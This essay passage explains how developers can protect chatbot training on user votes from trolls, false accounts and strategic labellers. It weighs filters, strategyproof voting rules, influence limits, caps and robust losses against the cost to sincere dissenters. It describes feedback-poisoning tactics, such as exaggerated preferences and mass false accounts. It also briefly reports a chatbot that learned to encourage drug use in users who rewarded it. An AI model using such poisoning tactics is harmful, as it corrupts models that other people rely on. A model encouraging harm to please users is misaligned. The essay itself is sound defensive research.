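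Developers could avoid some of these problems by writing a few hundred prompts themselves and occasionally asking users to rate the same answers to them. This would not expose anyone's private conversations, and experts could label some of the answers to provide a trusted standard for comparison. The developer could then use each person's record on the shared answers to weight their ratings in private conversations. But an attacker who recognised the shared prompts could rate those answers honestly and lie everywhere else.

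Hosseini and colleagues' method and *RE-PO* do not need users to rate the same answers, because they compare users through the model being trained. This makes them more practical for a chatbot but weakens the guarantee. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that the votes determine the scores and trust values, apart from the overall direction, requires the experts to have some comparisons in common. Without shared comparisons, the method relies on the model to generalize from one person's votes to another's. A campaign that supplied all the votes on a subject could therefore still pass as reliable, as SafetyMix's gaslight trolls did.

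## Telling an attack from an unusual preference

Suppose one user presses thumbs down under every joke because he finds jokes tiresome, and another does the same because she wants to make the chatbot duller for everyone. He is a sincere dissenter, someone with a genuine minority preference, and the developer would like to keep his votes while discounting hers. But if they rate the same answers, a trust score based on agreement with other users will be the same for both.

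### Why the votes cannot settle it

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a user who votes in an unusual way is a troll and not a dissenter:

odds = (trolls / dissenters) × (chance that a troll votes this way / chance that a dissenter votes this way)

If trolls and sincere dissenters are equally likely to cast a given set of votes, those votes can't be used to tell them apart. With one troll for every four dissenters, the chance that the user is a troll is 20%, and it is still 20% after a thousand votes. The estimate depends entirely on how common trolls are relative to dissenters, which the developer usually doesn't know.

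Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a related result for federated learning. There, many computers train a shared model on their own private data and send a central server only their proposed changes to the weights. Computer scientists call the broken or hostile ones Byzantine. A strange update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from honest but rare data, which makes it especially valuable. The server cannot tell which. In the worst case, every method leaves an error at least proportional to

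δ · ζ²

where δ is the share of contributors who may be hostile and ζ² measures how much the honest ones differ from each other. Longer training does not reduce this error. If all honest contributors want the same thing, ζ is 0 and the limit disappears.

This example adapts a construction from *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026). Suppose five users say how they would change the length of a chatbot's answers. Three want no change, one wants 100 words fewer and one wants 100 words more. The developer knows that one of the last two is an attacker, but not which one. If the attacker is the one who wants longer answers, the honest average is 25 words fewer. If it is the other, the honest average is 25 words more. The developer sees the same five requests either way, so any rule for estimating the honest average will be wrong by at least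 25 words in one of the two cases. Collecting more requests from each person would not help, because the attacker can imitate a sincere user for as long as necessary.

The problem gets worse with more attackers. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) includes a proof that no method can guarantee a good result once half the users may be hostile. But in the example with five users, a single attacker is enough to leave the developer unsure whether the feedback reflects an attack or an unusual preference.

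Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by discounting unusual contributions when nobody is attacking. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and gave different contributors different digits. When they averaged the contributions, the model was right 98.8% of the time. When they used the median, a standard defence against outliers, accuracy fell to 80.4% because the model learned only the most common digits.

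The researchers then had 5 of 25 contributors copy one honest contributor exactly. No filter can single out the copies as false, but they make one person's data look five times more common than it is. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, the median 64.3%, and Krum, a rule that picks the contribution closest to its neighbours, 37.3%.

The researchers propose bucketing, which averages contributions in small random groups before applying the median or another defence. Averaging makes rare data less likely to look like an outlier, but it also lets a single attacker contaminate a whole group. With groups of two, bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% in the test without attackers, and from 64.3% to 78.6% in the test with copies. The method does not identify the attackers, and these experiments used digits, not people's opinions.

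### Error or information

One view is that a developer should treat feedback that differs from other users' as error unless there is a good reason not to. When a question has a right answer, people who disagree with a large majority are usually mistaken. A shared chatbot also needs some default behaviour, and the most widely liked answer is a reasonable choice.

This view has some support even on a subjective question. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained models to predict how people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education would rate the politeness of a text. Models trained on majority votes often did better than models trained on everyone's individual ratings, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise. For offensiveness, however, they found no significant difference between the approaches.

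The opposing view is that feedback that differs from the majority's is useful information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent social groups and bias the models trained on the result. It also cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that their preferences about chatbots were subjective and depended on context. If 8% of users dislike jokes, a developer who removes their votes has a less accurate picture of what users want.

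The disagreement is largely about whether other people's votes are evidence of the right answer. Votes can be evidence of when a battle took place, but votes on a joke show only how popular it is.

Even a sincere preference does not always belong in training. Ivey and colleagues mention a finding that conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer could preserve that disagreement as a real difference between groups, or decide that the chatbot will not use such language regardless of who approves of it. The developer would have to make that choice even with more data on the annotators.

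### Removing spammers from paid ratings

The best test of whether filters remove dissenters comes from paid raters and survey respondents. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets of subjective ratings that still included the people the organisers had identified as spammers, and found two they could use among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people each rated the same 350 items for a study of safety in conversational AI, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 people answered 16 questions about their experience of online piecework, and 40 were spammers.

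The researchers ranked the raters with three common methods, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and checked who was left.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) resembles Dawid and Skene's method but has a simpler model of bad raters. It assumes that each rater gives the true answer with a fixed probability, called competence, and otherwise picks an answer out of habit. A rater with a competence of 0.7 who marks items "unsafe" 10% of the time when not paying attention has a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 chance of marking an unsafe item correctly. MACE estimates the true answers, competences and habits together from the ratings.

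CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures of agreement, one with the group's overall answer and one with other individual raters. It gives less weight to disagreement on items that divided the raters, so dissenting on an ambiguous item lowers a rater's score only slightly.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

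If two people agree on 80% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The researchers scored each rater by their average κ with the other raters.

None of the three methods worked well. Calling every rater honest would be right for 85% of raters in the safety study and 81% in the survey. No method beat that figure in the survey. In the safety study, MACE and kappa beat it slightly as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. The best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. In the safety study, that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

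Removing more people also distorted the results. The researchers compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average among the honest raters. In the survey, removing fewer than 5% of the raters made little difference, but beyond that every method moved the averages further from those of the honest raters. In the safety study, CrowdTruth did this fastest. The methods were removing honest people who disagreed, so the remaining ratings also tended to be less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth.

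Most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than honest raters. Their answers were unusually repetitive and so had very low entropy. Entropy measures how varied a person's answers are. It is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and about 1.6 for someone who uses three answers equally often.

To find out why the filters missed the real spammers, the researchers replaced them with two synthetic kinds. The table compares each method with removing nobody.

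| Method | Spammers who always gave the commonest answer | Spammers who answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | Perfect in the safety study, worse in the survey | Better in both |
| CrowdTruth | Worse in both | Better in both |
| Cohen's kappa | Worse in both | Better in both |

The filters therefore worked best on random spammers, who were rare in the real data. When honest people disagree a lot, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

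The result comes from only two datasets, and the organisers may have misidentified some of the spammers. They used manual checks and attention tests, and honest people sometimes fail attention tests. Still, the result should worry a developer who plans to remove a tenth of users for voting strangely.

### How paid spammers differ from trolls

Paid spammers want to finish quickly and collect the money. They do not care what happens to the ratings, and always clicking "No" suits them because it takes no thought. Users of a public chatbot earn nothing by voting, so those with no interest in the answers need not vote. A troll wants the votes to have an effect and may choose them carefully, so the repetitive habits that exposed some paid spammers may be much less common among trolls.

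Paid raters also rate whatever the organiser assigns. In both datasets, everyone rated every item, so the filters had far more overlapping ratings to compare than a chatbot's scattered votes would provide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions could shift many honest ratings in the same direction, even if the annotators never communicate. Chatbot users don't share a workplace, but a news story may have a similar effect on them.

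These differences make the study a poor guide to how many trolls a filter would catch. It is a better guide to what happens to honest users, because an agreement-based filter penalises them for disagreeing with others, whether the bad actors in the data are spammers or trolls. The penalties would probably be less accurate with sparser data.

### Models with room for honest disagreement

*Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of workers who reported how pictures made them feel. The model estimates each worker's reliability, the chance that the worker answers seriously, separately from their regularity, which measures how often they agree with other serious answers. A sincere dissenter would have high reliability and low regularity.

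The model estimates both numbers from agreement, so a worker who keeps disagreeing with conventional people will tend to look unreliable, even though the model allows for reliable dissenters. Suppose a conventional worker agrees with 80% of serious answers and would agree with another worker by chance 40% of the time. If the two agree about a picture, the formula doubles the odds that the other worker's answer was serious (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). If they disagree, it cuts those odds to a third (0.2 / 0.6).

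NUTMEG works like MACE but also uses information from outside the ratings, namely which subgroup each rater belongs to. It assumes that each item has one true answer per subgroup instead of one for everybody. A joke could be offensive to older raters and harmless to younger ones, and an older rater who called it offensive would not get a lower competence estimate.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible answers and received five ratings. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. MACE, majority vote and three other standard methods recovered the majority's answers well, but did worse on the minority's as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Raising the rate of random answers from 0 to 25% reduced its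 accuracy on the minority's answers by about 4% on average.

It also estimated individual raters' competence better, with a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who used MACE could mistake a capable group of dissenters for careless raters.

Small groups need many more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough to infer its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 were not enough. Much of this is due to chance, because if five raters are chosen at random for each item, a group that makes up 10% of the pool will have no rater on 59% of items, compared with 17% for a group that makes up 30%. NUTMEG fills these gaps using the group's ratings of other items on which the majority gave the same answer. This works poorly if the minority's tastes follow a different pattern.

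NUTMEG also has to know each rater's subgroup beforehand. The experiments used groups assigned by the researchers or demographic details supplied by raters. A chatbot company would have to ask users for personal information, and it might ask for the wrong kind, because people who dislike jokes may have nothing in common in age, race or education. Ivey and colleagues suggest inferring groups from how people rate instead, but they did not test this.

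An attacker could exploit either approach. Suppose a small group has 15 honest raters, and a campaign registers 20 false accounts that claim to belong to the group and always give the same wrong answers. NUTMEG estimates one true answer per group, so it would probably accept the campaign's answer as the group's and assign low competence to the honest members. The attack might leave the majority's answers unaffected, but it would harm the people the method is supposed to protect. A campaign would need fewer false accounts to do this to a smaller group.

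If a system inferred groups from ratings, attackers would not need to claim a false identity, because accounts that vote alike would form their own group. The NUTMEG experiments did not include such attacks. Their spammers answered at random, and random answers are the easiest bad ratings to distinguish from a group's shared opinion.

### What a filter does to 100,000 users

In this invented example, 2% of a chatbot's voters are trolls, 8% are sincere dissenters, and everybody votes equally often.

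| Users | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 200 |
| Dissenters | 8,000 | 40% | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | 88,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6.8% | 6,800 | 93,200 |

Of the 6,800 flagged users, only 1,800 (26%) are trolls, and another 47% are dissenters. The filters in SafetyMix were more precise, at about 52% to 67%, but half of the users there were trolls.

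Whether this filter is worth using depends on what the developer does with the result. If the developer ignores all votes from flagged users, trolls fall from 2% to 0.2% of the voters it counts, and dissenters fall from 8% to 5.2%. This removes most of the attack but understates the minority's size by about a third. That could be acceptable if the trolls are rewarding dangerous advice and the dissenters merely want fewer jokes. If the developer bans everyone the filter flags, it loses 5,000 honest users along with 1,800 trolls.

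Down-weighting flagged votes gives a result in between. If they count for half, trolls have about 1.1% of the influence and dissenters 6.6%. Compared with ignoring flagged votes, this treats dissenters better but gives trolls more than five times as much influence.

The result also depends on the number of trolls. If ordinary users replaced most of the trolls, leaving trolls as only 0.2% of users, the same filter would flag about 5,200 people, of whom 3% would be trolls. A developer who runs a filter continuously will therefore penalise mostly honest people in most months with few trolls.

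A second test could help if it measured something other than agreement with the majority. Suppose 80% of the flagged trolls fail it and only 10% of the flagged honest users do. Then 1,440 trolls and 500 honest users fail both tests, so 74% of this smaller group are trolls. But if the second test also measures agreement with the majority, dissenters will tend to fail both.

### Evidence besides agreement

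A second possible test is whether a person's votes are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to check this. The developer can repeat an item later, change its wording, swap the order of two answers, or compare a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. The researchers argue that genuine preferences should usually stay consistent across these checks.

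They tested the idea on data from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two very similar items from 0 to 100, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems.

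Many honest people would therefore fail a strict consistency test, while a troll who follows a simple rule would pass. Someone who votes down every joke is consistent, whatever their reason, and so are the paid spammers who always gave the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that a consistency test cannot detect when people read the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can apply their own reading every time. Consistency therefore helps to separate settled opinions from careless clicks, but does little to separate a dissenter from a determined troll.

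Comparing votes with behaviour may be more useful. Ghafouri and colleagues list the ability to predict actual choices as another sign of a real preference. Someone who rewards 50-word answers but keeps asking the chatbot to expand them probably wants longer ones, while someone who also asks for short answers is more likely to be sincere. An attacker could fake this too, but would have to put up with a worse chatbot or keep a separate account for ordinary use. The developer would have to link votes to the rest of a user's activity, which some privacy policies rule out.

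Stated reasons help when the developer can check them against the answer. "Too long" is a plausible complaint about a 600-word answer but an odd one about a 20-word answer. Ivey and colleagues mention a method by Weber-Genzel and colleagues in which annotators explain their labels and then judge the explanations, so that organisers can separate errors from valid disagreement. This takes much more work than pressing a button, so honest users may skip it. Trolls can also write plausible reasons themselves or use a chatbot to generate them in bulk.

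Timing is weak evidence of an attack. When Ye and colleagues collected ratings of pictures, the organisers refused to pay people who had worked very fast. The researchers later checked the ratings by hand and found about 200 suspicious workers, who had not necessarily spent less time on each picture than the others. They concluded that time was not an effective way to find spammers. A quick thumbs down may come from a troll who has not read the answer or from a programmer who saw the mistake at once.

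Expert labels help little on matters of taste. Ye and colleagues had no right answers to check workers against, because people feel differently about the same pictures. They searched for pictures that would give nearly everyone the same strong feeling, and found at most 138 among about 11,000. Few workers had rated any of them, so this check exposed only three suspects. Factual checks would also miss a troll who targeted only jokes.

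Finally, the developer can let people appeal. Some of the workers whom the organisers refused to pay wrote to argue their case, but they knew something had gone wrong because they had not received their money. Chatbot users would not notice that their votes had stopped counting, so the developer would have to tell them, which would also show attackers which accounts to abandon. For ignored votes, reviewing a random sample of flagged users might be more practical, and would show the developer how often the filter is wrong. The case for notice and an appeal is stronger for bans, because they affect people more.

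### When motive matters

A developer can reject some votes without knowing why the user cast them. If a user rewards a racial slur, the developer can refuse to train on that vote because the chatbot's rules forbid slurs, even if the user sincerely enjoys them. The developer can also reject votes for a false date or for code that exposes a password, because it can find those faults by checking the answer.

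When harmlessness and helpfulness conflict, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specific guidelines and labels tied to individual rules. A reviewer can judge more reliably whether an answer "gives instructions for making a weapon" than whether it is "bad".

| What the user rewards | What the developer can check | Does the user's motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule violation | The rule | No |
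| A false statement or broken code | A reliable source or a test | Not for this vote |
| Short answers or fewer jokes | Mainly the user's other behaviour | Yes |
| One side of a political or moral dispute | Often only part of the claim | Yes |

Applying rules to individual answers would remove the votes that could do the most direct harm, without reducing anyone's trust score for having unusual tastes. But some safety questions are unclear, and honest raters in the study of safety in conversational AI often disagreed about the same items. A developer who turns a narrow majority's opinion into a rule only hides this disagreement.

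Mistakes about matters of taste usually do less harm. A campaign against jokes would make a chatbot duller, but it would not endanger anyone. A developer might reasonably accept more doubtful votes on taste than on medical advice. Politics is harder, because neither side accepts the other's rules and a small shift in the model's answers could reach millions of people.

### Serving the dissenter separately

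Personalisation lets a developer follow an unusual preference without deciding whether it should apply to everyone. A user who votes down jokes gets fewer of them, and other users' answers stay the same. The developer has less need to know whether the user is sincere, because a troll who votes for nonsense changes only the answers that troll receives.

Taking the user into account may also avoid part of the problem that Karimireddy and colleagues describe. They show that their limit on accuracy no longer holds if a single model can satisfy every honest contributor. Honest contributions then become more alike as training continues, and attacks stand out. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer cannot satisfy both people who want jokes and people who don't, but one that takes the user into account might. The proof does not deal with chatbots, however.

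Developers can also personalise for groups. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out that when data contains several real clusters, each is an equally valid answer, and an algorithm that returns a list of answers has to include them all. On questions of taste, a developer could keep the whole list and let users pick a style, instead of using verified examples to choose one answer, as Charikar and colleagues proposed. A large campaign might get its own answer onto the list, but users would still have to choose it.

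Most users vote too rarely to train a model of their own, so the system also has to learn from other people. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes using anonymous feedback to learn a common set of directions in which preferences vary, then fitting the system to individual users. For a chatbot, one direction might run from brief to detailed and another from serious to playful. This approach needs less information about each person, but because all users share the directions, a campaign that distorted one could affect people who had never voted.

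Personalisation also assumes that people have stable preferences. A personal model would mostly learn noise from someone who rates the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another. When people disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question rather than personalising the model.

Some preferences are unsafe to follow even for the person who holds them. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use in the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. The rules that protect the shared model therefore have to apply to personalized versions of it too.

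A user may also care about what the chatbot tells other people. A believer who flags a joke about his religion may want the chatbot to stop telling that joke to anyone, but personalisation would remove it only from his own answers.

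## Strategic users, and limits on what any user can change

A developer who cannot tell a strategic user from a sincere dissenter can still combine their feedback in a way that makes lying less worthwhile. How well this works depends on what users report and on whether one person can open several accounts.

### The mean, the median and false accounts

Suppose five users want answer lengths of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each is less satisfied the further the chatbot's answers are from their ideal length. If the developer sets the length to the mean of their reports, honest reports give a length of 5. The user who wants 8 can report 10 instead, which raises the mean to 5.4, closer to his ideal.

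The others can exaggerate too. If all five do so as far as it helps them, they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the mean is 5.0 again. But the developer now sees two extreme camps and cannot tell that three of the five wanted a length between 4 and 6.

The median of the honest reports is 5. The last user gains nothing by reporting 10, because he is already above the median. He could move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would make the answers even shorter. Nobody else can gain by lying alone either. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey from 2022, credits the general result to Moulin, who showed in 1980 which rules have this property when the options lie along a line and each voter has one ideal point. Economists call such rules strategyproof. In this setting, the members of a group of real voters also cannot all gain by lying together.

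They do not resist false accounts. If the last user opens three and reports 10 from each, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 7. The mean would have risen slightly less, to 6.9. Moulin's result takes the list of voters as given, and the developer would have received the same reports from three real newcomers who wanted 10. Averaging the middle two reports, the usual practice when the number of accounts is even, also makes lying worthwhile again. The last user could now change his original report from 8 to 10 and get exactly the 8 he wants.

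Some rules resist both kinds of manipulation. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) discusses one called the target rule. The developer picks a target in advance, for example 5, and uses it if it lies between the shortest and longest lengths that users request. Otherwise, the developer uses the requested length closest to the target. In the example, three false accounts requesting 10 would not change the result, but 10,000 sincere users who wanted 10 would not change it either.

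Todo and colleagues cite a proof about rules that resist false accounts and are efficient, meaning that they never choose an outcome that could be improved for someone at nobody else's expense. Any such rule can be replaced, without making anyone better or worse off, by one that considers only which views at least one person holds and ignores how many people hold them. Developers collect feedback largely to learn those numbers. A chatbot's answers also vary in more than length. Todo and colleagues prove that when there are two features with three settings each, no fixed rule can both resist false accounts and be efficient.

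### What one strategic labeller can do

Chatbot users usually choose between answers rather than report numbers, but they can still have a reason to lie. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), training a reward model on pooled comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it.

Suppose three users like brief answers best, then detailed ones, then jokey ones. Two others like detailed answers best, then brief, then jokey. If each user's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, brief answers beat detailed ones by 8 points to 7. If the two pretend to like brief answers least, brief answers drop to 6 points and detailed ones win with 7. In a feedback system, the two would do this by choosing jokey answers over brief ones, even though they prefer the brief ones.

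*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this incentive in a simplified setting. Each of k labellers compares n pairs of outputs. A labeller's satisfaction with an output is a weighted sum of the output's features, and the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction. A strategic labeller answers as if his weights were different.

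In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about one feature of an answer, say brevity, and the second only about another, say warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. Honest labels favour A, because it gives the two people a total satisfaction of 1, compared with ¾ for B. The first labeller then pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity. A's apparent total falls to ½, below B's ¾, so the chatbot learns to give B. The first labeller's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

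A similar lie works against methods that maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeller, because the liar appears to be that labeller. A developer who adopts such a method to help small groups therefore also gives strategic users a new way to manipulate training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single lying labeller can reduce average satisfaction almost to zero. The liar slightly prefers an answer that nobody else wants, and that answer has a lot of some feature that no one cares about, such as bullet points. He then claims to care about bullet points as strongly as the model allows. Labellers in this setting show strong preferences by choosing consistently, so he only has to pick the answer with more bullet points nearly every time.

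The proof describes a worst case in which the other labellers have only weak preferences. With 101 labellers, each of the 100 honest ones has a preference one hundredth as strong as the one the liar claims. If their preferences were stronger, his exaggeration would not outweigh them.

### The price of honest incentives

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible outcome, where k is the number of labellers, and that collecting more labels does not help. They use a classic theorem on voting, which shows that a strategyproof method has to follow a single person, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Giving that second choice would nearly satisfy all ten,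 while a method that follows one person would satisfy only that person.

They avoid this limit by assuming that a chatbot can vary each feature without affecting the others. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from that person's votes, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. The chatbot then learns the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If the estimates were exact, nobody could gain by lying. In practice, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels each person provides, so halving it takes four times as many labels from each person.

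Leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the labelled examples cover the relevant answers, the loss compared with the best outcome is at most about

√(d / k) + k · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. With ten times as many labellers, each would need to provide a hundred times as many labels to keep the second term the same. Most users of a public chatbot vote only a few times.

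The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which does not happen when opinions are lopsided. If 30% of users dislike jokes and the other 70% do not care, the median weight on jokes is zero however many people vote. The 30% would then have no effect on the result, even though following their wishes would not make the other users worse off.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship. For each request, the chatbot gives the answer that one randomly chosen user would want. A user's report matters only when the chatbot picks that user, and then an honest report gets them the answer they want. This rule also loses almost all the achievable benefit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something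 and a large majority leans slightly the other way. But the rule lost only a limited share of the benefit on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled votes can be strategyproof. This requires that labellers always choose the answer they prefer, that the training questions match those the chatbot later receives, and that the chatbot varies its answers roughly in proportion to the votes. A vote then has the same effect however strongly the labeller feels, so labellers can't exaggerate. A chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer doesn't meet the third condition. Anyone who opens an extra account also still gets extra votes.

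Random dictatorship requires the developer to set each user's weight without looking at how that user votes, a condition many trust scores don't meet. If agreeing with others raises a user's weight, that user can gain by voting with the majority against their own taste.

Another option is to pay people in ways that encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes for subjective judgments that nobody can check. One of the simplest pays people when their answers match. Someone with a rare taste may then earn more by guessing the common answer, and anyone with two accounts can give matching answers from both. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and feedback buttons normally pay nothing.

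### Earning influence by being useful

A different approach, from recommender systems that predict what a customer will like from other people's ratings, is to make raters earn their influence by improving the predictions. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises one such method, the Influence Limiter, introduced in 2007.

Suppose the system is predicting how much Tess will like a film. Whenever another user rates the film, the system records how far that rating moves the prediction. Once Tess has rated the film herself, the system raises the balance of each rater who reduced the error and lowers the balance of each rater who increased it. It then limits each rater's next rating so that it can do no more harm than the rater's balance plus c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total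 damage the operator will accept.

If c is 1 and n is 100, a new account can do at most 0.01 units of harm, and an account that has reduced errors by 0.5 can do at most 0.51. Neither account's net harm can exceed 0.01, so a hundred false accounts can together do at most 1 unit of net harm. An attacker can still vote honestly for months and then use the influence this earns to do harm, but must first do almost as much good. The guarantee holds whatever share of the raters is honest. Rating honestly is also the best way to gain influence.

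The protection depends on what counts as harm. If the system scores errors about films and medicines in the same way, an attacker can gain influence by rating films and use it to distort predictions about medicines. The system also considers only the immediate change in a prediction, so it misses ratings that make later predictions less accurate.

This protection also restricts the early ratings of honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 false accounts instead of 100 doubles that maximum. They also prove that any equally robust system must discard about this much in the worst case, because an informed rater and a lucky guesser look alike until both have rated many items. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, a robust system must discard all the information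 in ratings. A user who votes only five times may never get past the initial restriction, which hardly matters to someone who rates thousands of items.

The method also needs a later rating to check whether an earlier one helped. For predictions about Tess, her own rating does this, but a shared chatbot has no single person whose taste can be the standard. Suppose the developer uses the next user's vote as the test, and 92% of users like jokes. A sincere vote against jokes will usually make the prediction worse, so the user who cast it loses influence for voting honestly. The score then measures agreement with the majority, which was the problem with many of the trust scores.

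A developer could keep a separate balance for each person or group whose taste the system is meant to predict. The abstract of *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a related protocol whose guarantee holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. But that protocol helps users decide whom to deal with, rather than training one model for all of them.

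Personalised systems also differ in how easily attackers can manipulate them. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour recommenders, which look for the users most similar to the customer, can be highly vulnerable. An attacker can copy a customer's known ratings to become one of their neighbours. The linear methods in the study were relatively robust.

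### Caps on each user

A cap on how many votes each person can contribute is simpler than an earned limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a cap matters because, when a developer pools all the votes, each user's weight is their share of them.

Suppose 990 users cast two votes each and ten heavy users cast 200 each. The ten make up 1% of users but supply about half the votes. If the developer counts at most ten votes per user, the heavy users' share falls to about 5%. This cap prevents a single enthusiast or troll from dominating the data, without requiring the developer to judge anyone's motives.

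It also discards 1,900 of the 3,980 votes. If the ten heavy users are programmers who report real faults all day, those may be the most useful votes the developer has. The developer could instead keep all 200 votes from each heavy user and give each vote a twentieth of the normal weight. Each heavy user's total influence would be the same, but the model would train on the full range of examples.

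False accounts can get around a cap. A general cap can also leave a user with a great deal of influence over a subject that almost nobody else rates, and the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* exploits this weakness. The developer could add a limit for each subject, so that no user supplies more than a tenth of the votes on it. Any subject with fewer than ten voters would then need outside checks before its votes could count. Those checks would slow down an attacker promoting an invented animal, but they would also delay legitimate feedback, such as corrections to the chatbot's Basque grammar from the only Basque speaker who provides them.

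### Losses that limit the pull of a vote

A developer can also use a simple method, changing the loss function (the formula that training minimizes) so that a single surprising vote has less effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several methods that assume an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the data, and some of these assume the adversary only reversed preferences.

Let m be the reward model's score for the answer a user chose minus its score for the one the user rejected. The model gives that choice a probability of σ(m). Under the usual loss, −log σ(m), a vote pulls on m with a strength of 1 − σ(m). Under a bounded loss, 1 − σ(m), the strength is σ(m) · [1 − σ(m)]. If m is −5, the model gives the user's choice a probability of less than 1%, and the vote's pull is 0.99 under the usual loss but 0.007 under the bounded one. With the bounded loss, a few false votes can therefore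 do little to overturn something the model has learned from many good ones.

Sincere minorities lose influence for the same reason. Suppose 8 of 100 users prefer answers without jokes. With the usual loss, training balances when the model predicts an 8% chance of that preference, because eight pulls of 0.92 towards it equal 92 pulls of 0.08 away from it. With the bounded loss, all 100 votes pull equally hard at that point, so the 92 outweigh the 8 and the prediction keeps falling towards zero instead of reflecting the minority's share.

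Bounded losses also offer little protection on subjects where the model does not clearly favor one answer, because the pull is greatest when m is near zero. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the main training method in *LLM Hypnosis*, has a loss of the same shape and did not prevent the attack. Its loss measures change from the start of training, so every vote starts where the pull is greatest, however implausible the answer is.

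### Certified bounds on an attacker who adapts

Attackers can sometimes watch a model change and adjust their votes, especially if the developer updates it every few hours. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper limits, called certificates, on the damage such an attacker can do.

Suppose a system keeps a running average of the length users say they want. Honest users want an average of 5, the scale ends at 10, and attackers supply 2% of the reports. Even if the attackers see every update, they can raise the long-run average only to 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.1. Bose and colleagues derive limits for harder problems by treating the attack as a sequence of decisions and calculating a bound, called a certificate, on what any strategy could achieve. They assume that each example has a fixed chance of being poisoned and that there is a limit to how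 extreme a poisoned example can be. They then choose training settings that keep a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the certificate low.

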